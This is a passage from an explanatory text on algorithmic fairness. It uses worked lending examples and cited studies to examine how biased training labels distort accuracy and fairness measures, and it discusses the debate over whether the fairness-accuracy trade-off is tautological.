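To see where the difference comes from, let η*(x) be the probability that someone with features x is really qualified, and η(x) the probability that the recorded label is positive. As an earlier section explained, the Bayes optimal classifier approves people for whom the probability is at least one half. If every label has the same chance q of being wrong,

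η(x) − ½ = (1 − 2q) × (η*(x) − ½)

The errors move every probability closer to one half, but no probability crosses one half as long as q is below one half. A developer would therefore approve the same people whether they maximised recorded accuracy or intended accuracy.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of this for errors of any pattern. It divides η(x) − ½ by η*(x) − ½, sets negative values to zero, and calls the result the relative signal strength. Where this is positive, the best classifier for the recorded labels agrees with the best classifier for the true labels, so the two disagree only about people whose probability the errors have pushed across one half.

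The same number of wrong labels can do no harm or a lot, depending on how they are distributed. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training neural networks on artificial data with known true labels. When the errors were random, accuracy on the true labels held up until the error rate approached a tipping point, which is one half for two classes and higher for more. When examples far from the true boundaries between classes were the most likely to be mislabelled, accuracy dropped significantly with only 10 or 20 per cent of labels wrong. An officer who rejects clearly qualified applicants because of where they live makes the second kind of error.

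### Errors that follow group membership

Suppose officers record a fraction f of group B's qualified members as unqualified and make no other mistakes. Then for members of group B,

η(x) = (1 − f) × η*(x)

For someone who is certainly qualified, this drops below one half only if f is more than one half. For borderline applicants, a smaller f is enough. If η*(x) is 60 per cent, any f above one sixth makes refusal the more accurate prediction on the records.

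In the example of the 200 applicants, f is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. Suppose the model's features show only who is qualified and who belongs to group B. A qualified member of group B then has a 60 per cent chance of a good label, so approving all 50 still gives the highest recorded accuracy for them. The model can't reproduce the records, because its features don't distinguish the 20 applicants the officers marked down from the other 30. The second classifier, which makes no mistakes about who is qualified, therefore has the highest recorded accuracy.

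If the officers mark down 30 of the 50 instead, q rises to 15 per cent and the result depends on the features:

| What the features reveal | Most accurate classifier on the records | Recorded accuracy | Intended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | approves all the qualified | 85% | 100% |
| Qualification and group | refuses everyone in group B | 90% | 75% |
| Qualification, group and whom the officers marked down | copies the records | 100% | 85% |

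Each extra piece of information raises recorded accuracy, but adding group membership lowers intended accuracy by 25 points. A qualified member of group B has only a 40 per cent chance of a good label, so the model refuses them all. The officers did better, since they approved 20 of them. With still more detail, the model refuses only the people the officers refused.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, note that removing group membership from the features is largely ineffective in practice, because other features encode the same information. If it worked, it would return the model to the first row.

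Ceccon and colleagues measured how much these stand-ins matter when favourable training labels are flipped to unfavourable ones. For each dataset they trained a separate model to guess group membership from the other features, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In a dataset of incomes, the model scored 0.93 at guessing gender. Flipping a fifth of women's favourable labels widened the equal opportunity gap, measured on the original labels, from 8 to 21 percentage points, and flipping all of them widened it to 55. In datasets on recidivism and employment, the models scored only about 0.69 and 0.68 at guessing race, and the gap did not change significantly even when every favourable label in the disadvantaged group was flipped.

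They also removed the features most closely tied to gender from the income data, one at a time. The wrong labels widened the gap less as the remaining features became less predictive of gender.

Wrong labels can still do damage when the gap is small. In the employment data, the model got worse at recognising people with favourable labels in both groups as more labels were flipped. It could hardly tell the groups apart, so it applied what it had learned from the wrong labels to everyone.

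## Why the measured price of fairness depends on the fairness measure

The accuracy a bank appears to give up for fairness can vary widely with the fairness measure it chooses, even on the same data. Wrong labels can distort the accuracy score whichever measure the bank uses. Under equal opportunity and equalised odds, they can also distort the fairness score, making an unfair classifier look fair or a fair one look unfair. They do not distort the fairness score under demographic parity, which does not use the labels.

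### The price of demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on what demographic parity costs. Write b_A and b_B for the base rates of two groups, and e_A and e_B for a classifier's error rates in them. If the classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

e_A + e_B ≥ |b_A − b_B|

The proof is short. Within a group, the number of approvals minus the number of good labels equals the false positives minus the false negatives. That difference can't be larger than the two kinds of mistake added together. So if the classifier approves the same share p of each group,

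|b_A − p| ≤ e_A and |p − b_B| ≤ e_B

The distance from b_A to b_B is at most the distance from b_A to p plus the distance from p to b_B, so the two error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half the gap or more. These bounds hold however the classifier works. If the bank allows the approval rates to differ by d, the same steps give a lower bound of |b_A − b_B| − d on the sum of the error rates.

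In the example of the three classifiers, the recorded base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.2. The classifier that approves exactly the qualified people has the lowest total the bound allows, with a recorded error rate of zero in group A and 0.2 in group B. But half of each group is actually qualified, so on the intended labels the base rates are equal, the bound is zero and this classifier makes no mistakes. Its measured loss of accuracy comes entirely from the officers' labels.

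Often the officers' mistakes would account for only part of the measured loss of accuracy. Suppose instead that 40 members of group B are qualified and the officers mark down 10 of them. The recorded base rates are still 0.5 and 0.3, so the bank calculates the same bound. One way to achieve parity is to approve the 50 qualified people in group A and, in group B, all 40 qualified people and 10 others. This classifier makes 20 recorded errors, of which 10 correct the officers' mistakes and 10 are approvals of unqualified people.

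The parity policy has a recorded accuracy of 90 per cent and an intended accuracy of 95 per cent. Copying the records would also give an intended accuracy of 95 per cent, because it would refuse 10 qualified people. A bank that moved from copying to parity would therefore lose 10 points of recorded accuracy but no intended accuracy, although it would replace 10 wrongful refusals with 10 loans to unqualified people.

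More generally, if the officers mark down a fraction f of group B's qualified members and label everyone else correctly, and b* stands for an intended base rate, then

b_A − b_B = (b*_A − b*_B) + f × b*_B

In the changed example, the recorded gap of 0.2 consists of a real difference of 0.1 and 0.1 from the officers' mistakes, but the bank knows only the total.

Labels that err in group B's favour can hide a real loss of accuracy. If only 30 members of group B were qualified and the officers wrongly passed 20 more, the recorded base rates would be equal and parity would appear to require no loss of accuracy. Measured against the intended labels, parity would lower accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. Recorded outcomes can err in favour of a disadvantaged group, as Fogliato and colleagues' finding about arrests for assault and robbery illustrates.

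Zhao and Gordon also point out that their bound weights both groups equally, whereas overall accuracy weights them by size. If group A had 900 members and group B had 100, with the same base rates as before, approving exactly the qualified people would produce 20 recorded errors among 1,000 people. Parity would then seem to lower overall accuracy by only 2 percentage points, although the recorded error rate in group B would still be 20 per cent.

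### How closely the label follows the group

The bound uses only the base rates. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, also take into account what a person's features reveal. As before, let η(x) be the probability that someone with features x has a good recorded label. Let r(x) be the probability that the person belongs to group A, the group with the higher approval rate. The most accurate classifier under a demographic parity requirement approves people for whom

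η(x) − ½ > λ × (r(x) − c)

Here λ sets the weight given to fairness, and c is a fixed reference point for the group probability. When λ is zero, this is the ordinary Bayes optimal classifier. As λ increases, the cut-off rises for people whose features suggest group A and falls for people whose features suggest group B. The price of fairness is the number of extra errors caused by the decisions that change as a result. Each changed decision adds |2η(x) − 1| expected errors, as explained in an earlier section.

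Fairness requires a large loss of accuracy when the features that predict a good label also reveal who is in group A. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a single feature x that runs from −1 to 1. People have a good label if x is above zero and belong to one group if x is above t. At t = 0, the label and the group coincide. As t rises, they coincide for fewer people, and the developer can demand more fairness before losing any accuracy.

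Biased labels are more closely tied to group membership. Marking down group B's qualified members lowers η(x) for people whose features suggest group B and leaves it unchanged for people who clearly belong to group A. For example, when the officers marked down 30 of group B's 50 qualified members and the model could see qualification and group, the most accurate classifier on the records refused everyone in group B. To reach parity, the bank must overturn 50 refusals of people with a 40 per cent chance of a good label. Each reversal adds 0.2 expected errors, for a total of 10, which lowers recorded accuracy by 5 percentage points. If the labels had been correct, the most accurate classifier would already have satisfied parity, with no loss of accuracy.

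Menon and Williamson stress that the trade-off they measure is inherent in the problem, not in the technique for solving it. But they define the problem to include the distribution of the recorded labels. A better technique won't remove the 5-point loss in accuracy, but more careful officers would have prevented it by producing different labels.

### Fairness scores from the wrong labels

For measures that use the label, the fairness score can be wrong. The table below gives the rates that the main measures compare in the three-classifier example, with group A first and group B second. The true positive rate is the share of people with a good label whom the classifier approves, and the false positive rate is the share of people with a bad label whom it approves.

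| Rates in groups A and B | Copies the records | Approves exactly the qualified | Adds 20 unqualified people from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (same for either label) | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| True positive rate, recorded labels | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| True positive rate, intended labels | 1 and 0.6 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.6 |
| False positive rate, recorded labels | 0 and 0 | 0 and 20/70 | 0 and 20/70 |
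| False positive rate, intended labels | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 20/50 |
| Error rate, recorded labels | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.2 |
| Error rate, intended labels | 0 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.4 |

Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, and equalised odds also compares false positive rates. Another measure, which Zhao and Gordon call accuracy parity, compares error rates.

The classifier that copies the records refuses 40 per cent of group B's qualified members. Measured against the recorded labels, however, it is 100 per cent accurate and fully satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and accuracy parity. A bank using any of these three measures would therefore conclude that fairness requires no loss of accuracy, while a bank using demographic parity on the same file would find a loss of 10 percentage points.

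*FairBalance* (2021) attributes the popularity of equalised odds to the fact that the measure always permits a classifier that matches every label. This is a strength when the labels are right, but a classifier that matches biased labels repeats every discriminatory decision they record.

The classifier that approves exactly the qualified people scores badly on equalised odds because it approves 20 of the 70 group B members with bad labels and no group A members with bad labels. The bank would therefore judge a classifier that makes no mistakes to be both less accurate and less fair than one that copies the officers' discriminatory decisions, so the file shows no trade-off in this case.

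Equal opportunity cannot separate the three classifiers, since each approves all 30 members of group B with good labels. The recorded score says nothing about the 20 qualified people outside that set. (It can still be right if the officers picked those 20 at random and the classifier can't tell them from the other 30, for reasons that a later section gives.)

The direction of the labelling errors determines which fairness measure they distort. The bank's officers gave qualified people negative labels, which distorts the recorded false positive rate. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) analyses the opposite pattern, in which errors change the mix of people labelled positive but not the features of people labelled negative, as would happen if officers gave positive labels to unqualified members of one group at random. In that case, cut-offs that equalise false positive rates on the biased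 data also do so on the correct data, but cut-offs that equalise true positive rates do not. Cut-offs that achieve demographic parity on the biased data also achieve it on the correct data, whichever direction the errors take.

Biased labels can also create a conflict between fairness measures. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds only if the base rates are equal or its approvals are unrelated to the label. To see why, note that a group's approval rate is b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by

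(b_A − b_B) × (TPR − FPR)

The product is zero only when one of its two factors is zero. In Bargh and colleagues' example, 33 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other repay their mortgages on time. A bank can satisfy both measures by approving 30 per cent of everyone, whether they would repay or not, but that classifier is useless.

Bargh and colleagues recommend checking for a gap in base rates before relying on demographic parity. This check is sensible if the labels are sound. In the three-classifier example, it would find a gap of 0.2, which would suggest that the bank has to choose between the measures. But a classifier that approves exactly the qualified people satisfies both measures on the intended labels.

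### A measured gap that shrank while the true gap grew

Outside invented examples, researchers can rarely compare a fairness score with the true one. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, made this possible by deliberately damaging good labels. They used 30,000 photographs of faces with outlines that a model had to learn to draw. They shrank the outlines for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. After training models on the altered data, they scored each model against both the altered outlines and the originals. The score was the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. The fairness gap was the men's score minus the women's.

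| Share of women's outlines altered | Gap measured on the altered outlines | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

Someone with only the altered outlines would have concluded that the second model was slightly fairer, when its true gap was about three times as large. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". It probably occurs because a model trained mostly on shrunken outlines learns to draw women's outlines too small, so its mistakes match those in the test labels, just as the copying classifier's mistakes match the officers'.

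The measured gap can also be too large. When Parikh and colleagues enlarged half of the women's outlines instead of shrinking them, the measured gap was 8.28 points, but the true gap was 1.65. A developer trying to close the measured gap would have been addressing a difference that came mostly from faulty labels.

They also tried a standard remedy, which penalises a model during training for unequal true and false positive rates, calculated on the altered outlines. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the true gap was 5.7 points with the penalty and 5.5 without it. On a collection of skin images, where half of the darker-skinned group had outlines from less careful annotators, the penalty cut the true gap from 19.6 to 13.9 points, while the average score fell from 81.7 to 79.8. So a fairness rule based on biased labels can still help, but the measured gap doesn't reliably show whether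 it has. The errors in the face data were artificial, and real annotators' errors may be less regular.

### Whether label-based measures preserve bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, object to label-based measures on more general grounds. They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduces every label always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if not. They count 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving, including equal opportunity and equalised odds, and classify demographic parity as bias transforming. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected characteristic, such as race or sex.

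*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that if police are more likely to decide unfairly that members of minorities have violated parole, equalised odds allows a classifier to do the same.

Wachter and colleagues read European Union non-discrimination law as aiming at substantive equality, which means removing the disadvantages that hold groups back as well as treating like cases alike. Measures that compare error rates use past outcomes as the standard of correctness, so they risk "freezing" past injustice. Wachter and colleagues describe equalised odds as demographic parity conditional on the label, because it permits any difference in approval rates that the label accounts for. An employer who adopts it has in effect decided that the label justifies the difference.

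That decision needs a justification, which the label may not provide. An employer might train a model on records of which past recruits passed probation, but some may have failed because their workplace was hostile. Wachter and colleagues argue that if someone has shown a significant disparity, using a bias-preserving measure gives claimants initial evidence of discrimination. The employer then has to justify the disparity.

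Their opening example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used in 2020 after the pandemic prevented school-leaving exams. It fitted pupils' grades to their school's past results, so strong pupils at schools with weak records received lower marks than they deserved. This disproportionately affected pupils from ethnic minorities. The algorithm would have seemed well designed if judged only by how well it reproduced historical patterns.

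One reply is that the definition concerns what a measure permits, and a measure can permit a biased classifier without requiring one. In the three-classifier example, the classifier that makes no mistakes also satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels. It fails equalised odds, so "bias preserving" describes that measure better. A bias-transforming measure does not guarantee that any bias goes away either. The third classifier satisfies demographic parity while repeating all 20 of the officers' mistakes.

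The definition also does not depend on whether the labels are wrong. If a bank's labels correctly record who repays, a classifier that reproduces them lends to the people who will repay. Wachter and colleagues concede that a lender who blindly enforced demographic parity could give loans to people whose wages are too low to repay them, and that the resulting bankruptcies could worsen inequality. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, argue that the right definition of fairness depends on what one assumes about how the data are biased. On that view, we can't fault a measure without first saying what is wrong with the labels.

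The law gives some support to both sides. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, write that British law, which is broadly similar to EU law here, recognises real differences between individuals. They criticise research focused on parity for ignoring these differences and failing to separate the truth from a model's estimate of it. But they add that direct discrimination is unlawful even where the groups really differ. Until 2012, for example, insurers could use sex to set premiums because it predicted risk, but the European Court of Justice ended the practice.

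Wachter and colleagues also argue, more modestly, that a developer should decide whether the biases in the labels are acceptable before using a label-based measure. These replies don't refute that claim. Wachter and colleagues don't say that every bias-transforming measure is a suitable alternative.

European courts have not adopted any of these measures as a fixed test. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) describes a case in which 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met an employment requirement, and the court did not think the women's share was considerably smaller. A court that finds a disadvantage may still accept it if the employer can justify it, and a model's accuracy on test data might count as a justification.

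*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* discusses a recruitment tool that Amazon was developing in 2017. The tool learned from past hiring, mostly of men, and marked down CVs that mentioned, for example, a women's chess team. Past managers may have misjudged women's ability, or inequality may have left fewer women with the right skills. If the managers misjudged women, the tool's accuracy on past hiring decisions is poor evidence that it finds good employees, and so a poor justification for the disparity.

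## The argument that the trade-off is tautological

An employer who defends a recruitment tool by its accuracy on past hiring decisions is relying on the same decisions that may have made the tool biased. Cooper and Abrams think research on the fairness-accuracy trade-off has this flaw. They reason that accuracy depends on labels, and that labels carry past unfairness towards disadvantaged groups. Researchers who set fairness against accuracy are then "positioning fairness in trade-off with unfairness, which is tautological".

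The argument has five steps:

1. Accuracy is the share of predictions that agree with the recorded labels.
2. The recorded labels encode past unfairness.
3. So measured accuracy encodes past unfairness.
4. So a trade-off between fairness and measured accuracy is a trade-off between fairness and unfairness.
5. A trade-off between fairness and unfairness is tautological.

### From biased labels to a trade-off with unfairness

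Step 1 is a definition, and choosing a different score would not avoid the problem. AUC and F1, which *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) lists as typical alternatives to accuracy, also compare predictions with recorded labels.

Step 2, that the labels encode past unfairness, is true of only some data. Cooper and Abrams allow for this by making their conclusion conditional on step 2. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, describes a case where it may well be false: models that detect skin cancer from photographs, with labels from biopsies that a pathologist has examined under a microscope. Melanoma is more common in some skin types than in others, so a model that had to flag the same share of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients would lose accuracy by sending healthy people for biopsies, missing cancers,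 or both. Cofone adds that if the labels were doctors' first impressions, a fairness rule might improve the diagnoses.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps if "encodes" means "partly reflects", but Step 4 needs a stronger assumption. Recorded accuracy counts both correct predictions and predictions that repeat mistakes in the records, and a fairness rule can reduce either. Three examples from earlier sections show the difference. In each, a bank with 200 applicants stops copying its officers' records and loses 10 points of recorded accuracy.

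| What the bank does instead of copying the records | Fall in recorded accuracy | Part of the fall due to repeating fewer wrong labels | Change in intended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves exactly the qualified, who make up half of each group | 10 points | 10 points | +10 points |
| Reaches parity when 50 of group A and 40 of group B are qualified | 10 points | 5 points | none |
| Reaches parity by adding 20 unqualified people from group B | 10 points | none | −10 points |

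The first row is the only one in which the bank gives up nothing but unfairness. Yet the labels encode discrimination in all three rows, so "accuracy is unfairness" does not follow from "accuracy partly encodes unfairness". The bank can give up some accuracy without giving up the part that encodes unfairness.

Step 4 is also hard to reconcile with another of Cooper and Abrams's complaints, that the trade-off "forecloses the very reasonable possibility that accuracy is generally in accord with fairness". Accuracy can't be the opposite of fairness and also generally agree with it. The two statements are compatible only if "accuracy" means recorded accuracy in one and intended accuracy in the other. Once we separate these two kinds of accuracy, the conflict between fairness and recorded accuracy depends on how the labels went wrong, which is an empirical question.

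### What "tautological" could mean

In logic, a tautology is a statement that is true whatever the facts are. "Less unfairness means more fairness" is a tautology if both words refer to the same quantity, but in this research they usually don't. Demographic parity compares approval rates, whereas the bank's labels are unfair because officers wronged particular people. In the last row of the table, the bank achieves parity without helping any of those people.

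One part of the trade-off is nearly tautological. The best classifier that meets a fairness condition cannot be more accurate than the best classifier overall. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) calls the trade-off intuitive for this reason. But the inequality holds for both perfect and biased labels, so it does not depend on past discrimination. It also does not show that accuracy falls at all. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) defines a trade-off as a case in which the fairness condition lowers the highest attainable accuracy, and whether that happens depends on the data.

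People also use "tautological" to mean uninformative. Someone who knows that the officers marked down qualified members of group B learns little from hearing that a model which approves those people disagrees with the officers. The size of the disagreement may still be informative, since it measures how much discrimination the old model repeated, provided that the number of correct matches has stayed the same. But the bank can't learn from it whether the fairer model makes worse decisions, and the measured trade-off can even be misleading about this. In the school-performance experiment in *ABCFair*, the methods that did better on the usual trade-off did worse on the less biased labels.

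A third reading is that the choice of measure is circular. Suppose a ministry rated appeal judges by how often they upheld the lower court. Every wrongful conviction they overturned would lower their rating, so a low rating would not be evidence that they overturned too many convictions. Accuracy measured against recorded labels has the same defect when a fairness rule is meant to correct those labels. Wick and colleagues described this problem two years before Cooper and Abrams and called it "modeling-evaluating dualism". They wrote that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then tacitly drop the concern when evaluating those models.

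Cooper and Abrams's argument is strongest on this reading, which needs only the first three steps but supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. The appeal judges may also be overturning sound convictions, and their rating can't show whether they are. Similarly, because the score is circular, a fall in recorded accuracy doesn't show whether a fairer model is better or worse.

### Which fairness measures the argument fits

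Cooper and Abrams mostly discuss equal opportunity, but their argument fits demographic parity better. They treat past discrimination as affecting accuracy but not fairness. As the previous section showed, wrong labels can distort the equal opportunity score but do not affect the demographic parity score.

Biased labels don't always produce a trade-off between accuracy and equal opportunity. The classifier that copies the bank's records satisfies equal opportunity on those records without losing accuracy. Even when there is a trade-off, the classifier doesn't always repeat less unfairness. In Wang and colleagues' example, equal opportunity lowered accuracy on the recorded labels without reducing the number of wrong labels that the classifier repeated.

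In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) make a version of the objection that covers both kinds of measure. They call the trade-off "in se a false one" because researchers measure fairness and accuracy on data they assume to be biased, which biases both measurements. This version avoids claiming that accuracy is unfairness. "False" may still be too strong, since a biased measurement can be roughly right, but the records alone don't show what the bank is giving up.

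The tautology argument is strongest for demographic parity when discrimination has distorted the recorded labels but the groups have equal rates of the intended label. A perfect classifier then loses measured accuracy only where discrimination has distorted the labels, as in the first row of the table.

Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, gives a different argument against the trade-off for measures that use the label. He argues that equal opportunity and equalised odds incorporate accuracy, so for these measures fairness and accuracy "can't be at odds". But a rule that error rates be equal doesn't require them to be low. As Smith and colleagues explain, if the most accurate model makes unequal errors and nobody can improve its predictions for the worse-off group, the only way to equalise the errors is to make its predictions worse for the better-off group. *Embracing Contradiction* claims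 only that such measures often involve little or no trade-off. It cites Hardt and colleagues as evidence, although in their credit-score example both measures noticeably reduced the lender's profit.

### The burden of proof

Cooper and Abrams also object to the phrase "the cost of fairness". Calling fairness a cost implies that it needs to be justified, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a fairer model and treats the existing accuracy as the natural starting point. If the labels are biased, some of that accuracy may come from reproducing discrimination, and nobody is entitled to keep accuracy gained that way.

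The burden of proof matters in American discrimination law. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. An organisation may defend the practice as a business necessity, and the outcome can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. According to Cofone, courts and administrative bodies have said that the alternative must be equally or comparably effective. If they measure effectiveness by recorded accuracy, a model could fail this test because it corrects the officers' mistakes. Upstart similarly appealed to accuracy when it rejected Relman Colfax's standard for choosing a fairer model.

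Cofone would move the burden to the other side. He proposes that anyone who claims an inevitable trade-off in a particular setting should have to show that

- the fairness measure does not itself incorporate accuracy,
- the recorded outcome closely tracks what the model is supposed to predict, and
- the recorded outcome is not biased.

The third condition is too strong. In the middle row of the table above, the officers' labels are biased, but 50 members of one group and 40 of the other really are qualified. A bank that could identify exactly those 90 people would have to give up 5 points of intended accuracy to reach parity. So biased labels don't rule out a real trade-off. Cofone acknowledges in a footnote that a fairness adjustment can over-correct.

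Because accuracy is measured against the disputed labels themselves, the burden of proof should be shared more evenly. Anyone who relies on an accuracy score should show that the labels behind it are sound, and anyone who uses demographic parity to correct those labels should show that the groups are alike in what the labels were meant to record.

### Is the harmony of fairness and accuracy also true by definition?

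A critic can also call the opposite claim, that fairness and true accuracy go together, tautological. If researchers define the true labels as the fair ones, that result is unsurprising. Wick and colleagues raised this objection against their own work. They ran simulations, described in a later section, in which the intended label was independent of group membership, and reported that fairer classifiers could be more accurate on those labels. They admitted that, put so generally, the claim "appears to beg the question".

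They answered that a fair classifier need not be accurate. One that approves people by tossing a coin satisfies demographic parity. In the first row of the table, where half of each group is qualified, it would be right about half the applicants on average, compared with 90 per cent for the classifier that copies the biased records. Wick and colleagues added that wrong labels in the training data move a model's predictions away from the true labels. Under their assumption, fairness can therefore improve accuracy but is not guaranteed to.

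This answers only part of the objection. Under the equal-groups assumption, a classifier that gets everyone right must approve the same share of each group. That is true by definition, so an experiment confirming it would show nothing new. But whether a fairness rule improves an imperfect classifier depends on whose predictions the rule changes.

For imperfect classifiers, fairness and accuracy can conflict even when the groups are equal and every label is correct. Cofone draws on economists' theory of statistical discrimination to describe how this can arise when two groups are equally skilled but the available signals of skill are noisier for one of them. In an extreme case, 40 of the 100 applicants in each group are qualified. From its data, the bank can tell exactly which members of group A are qualified but can tell nothing about individuals in group B.

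The most accurate policy is to approve the 40 qualified people in group A and refuse everyone in group B, since each member of group B has a 40 per cent chance of being qualified. The bank is then right about 160 of the 200 applicants, or 80 per cent. The best way to reach parity is to approve 40 members of group B at random as well. On average, 16 of them will be qualified and 24 will not, and the bank will still refuse 24 qualified members of group B, so accuracy falls to 76 per cent.

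The 4-point loss arises because the bank knows too little about group B. It could avoid the loss by learning more about those applicants, but with the data it has, the trade-off is real. Fairness and accuracy are therefore guaranteed to be compatible only for a perfect classifier, which no bank has.

Favier and colleagues propose "framing fairness as accuracy in the underlying fair world", which makes explicit that the harmony between fairness and accuracy is partly a matter of definition. Under this framing, a developer assumes that a fair set of labels exists and that some process distorted it, then looks for methods that would recover a model accurate on the fair labels.

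Data can contradict these assumptions, which makes the argument less circular than it sounds. Suppose a bank assumes that its officers wrongly marked down 40 per cent of group B's qualified members, regardless of their other characteristics, and never passed an unqualified one. Then no type of applicant in group B could have good labels more than 60 per cent of the time, except by chance. If the bank finds a type with good labels 80 per cent of the time, it has to give up the assumption. But passing this check does not prove that the groups are equal, since labels that reflect a real difference could pass it too.

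### Earlier versions of the argument

Psychologists who study employment tests encountered this problem long before employers used machine learning to hire. They call the outcome a test should predict, such as a supervisor's rating, the criterion, and they call a distortion in it criterion bias. Their version of the trade-off is the "diversity-validity dilemma". According to the articles Cofone quotes, the tests that best predict success at work tend to be those on which minority applicants do worst. If supervisors underrate minority employees, the ratings cause part of this dilemma, because a test can gain validity by predicting the supervisors' prejudice.

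In machine learning, Benjamin Fish and two co-authors recognised the problem of circular accuracy measurement five years before Cooper and Abrams, in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (2016). As Wick and colleagues quote them, they regretted that researchers "only have biased data" and so cannot test a classifier against "an unbiased ground truth". Anyone who wants parity must therefore accept lower measured accuracy. Fish and his co-authors simulated biased labels and tested how well a method handled the bias they had added. They concluded that accuracy and bias scores alone are not enough to judge fair learning algorithms.

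How widely researchers understood the point was disputed when Wick and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They cited ten works on the trade-off and named only two that mentioned biased labels. They suggested that the problem might be so obvious to most researchers that they didn't think to mention it. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer thought Wick and colleagues might be "attacking a straw man".

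According to this reviewer, most fairness papers work in one of two settings. In some, researchers assume that the labels are correct and fair, so a perfect classifier is also fair, and they study what happens when classifiers are imperfect. In others, researchers assume that the labels are biased and know that the trade-off is with accuracy "as measured on incorrect and biased data". The reviewer accepted that many papers state their assumptions poorly but denied that researchers confuse the two settings. The reviewer also complained that Wick and colleagues had not given Fish and his co-authors credit for simulating label bias first.

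After reading the authors' response, the reviewer partly conceded: "I might have underestimated the confusion about label bias in the community". The reviewer called clarifying the assumptions a valuable contribution and changed the paper's score. Another reviewer had described the reframing as critical for the field from the start. According to the meta-review, NeurIPS accepted *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) for its ideas, despite finding its technical contribution and experiments weak. One reviewer said the paper had already changed how they thought about parts of algorithmic fairness.

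The reviewer's original account is wrong on one point, the claim that there is no trade-off between fairness and true accuracy in either setting. The example of the uninformative data on group B shows that this claim is guaranteed to hold only for perfect classifiers. For demographic parity, the groups must also be equal.

Later publications suggest that the concession was justified. Cofone quotes a 2023 call from DARPA, the American military's research agency, that refers to "well-studied trade-offs between accuracy and fairness". *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* still described the trade-off in 2024 as "generally accepted as ubiquitous", though it noted exceptions. People can believe in a widespread trade-off and still understand that labels may be biased, but such statements give a lender or a court no reason to ask which kind of accuracy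 is meant.

Cooper's 2020 workshop paper, *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, came closer to the 2021 argument but did not call the trade-off tautological. Cooper argues that researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave their ethical ones unstated. For example, work on the trade-off often assumes that accuracy has no ethical dimension of its own. Cooper's main complaint was about a proposed remedy.

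Dutta and colleagues, whose theorem the next section takes up, proposed the remedy of collecting more information about members of the disadvantaged group, so that a classifier could more easily separate the qualified from the unqualified. Cooper objected that this places the burden of surveillance on people whom the authorities already watch more closely than others. Cooper thought the extra collection would almost certainly be unfair in mortgage lending but might be more tolerable in health care. The objection applies to the bank that knows nothing about individuals in group B, since it can remove its trade-off only by learning more about them.

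Cooper also recommended that researchers vary their ethical assumptions and see whether their conclusions survive, as they already do with mathematical ones.

### Replies to Cooper and Abrams

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, reject the 2021 paper's reasoning outright. They read Cooper and Abrams as arguing that fairness and accuracy conflict because researchers frame them as an optimisation problem. They say this argument rests on "a causal fallacy", because framing a problem in a certain way cannot create differences between groups that already exist in the population. They argue that where such differences exist, any accurate classifier will reflect them.

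The reply is sound against the claim about framing, but it largely fails to address the claim about labels. Poe and El Mestari attribute unequal outcomes to an unrepresentative sample or poor model, to real differences in the population, or to both, but they don't consider wrong labels. They would fix inaccurate outcomes with a more representative sample or a more robust model, and neither would help the bank if its officers marked down the new applicants in the same way.

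They also argue that fairness and accuracy can agree only where the groups are alike, and that nobody needs a fairness method there. The first row of the table is a counterexample to the second claim. The groups are equally qualified, but the classifier that copies the records approves 50 people in one and 30 in the other.

Poe and El Mestari accept that a fairness constraint sometimes raises accuracy if the data were unrepresentative enough. They call this "happenstance" and say that accuracy cannot rise further once the outcomes are as similar as the groups really are. In the middle row of the table, intended accuracy rises from 95 to 100 per cent if the bank raises approvals in group B from 30 to 40 by adding the people its officers wronged. If it then adds 10 unqualified people to reach parity, accuracy falls back to 95 per cent. But the first gain is not happenstance if the bank knows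 which group its officers marked down and can find the people they wronged.

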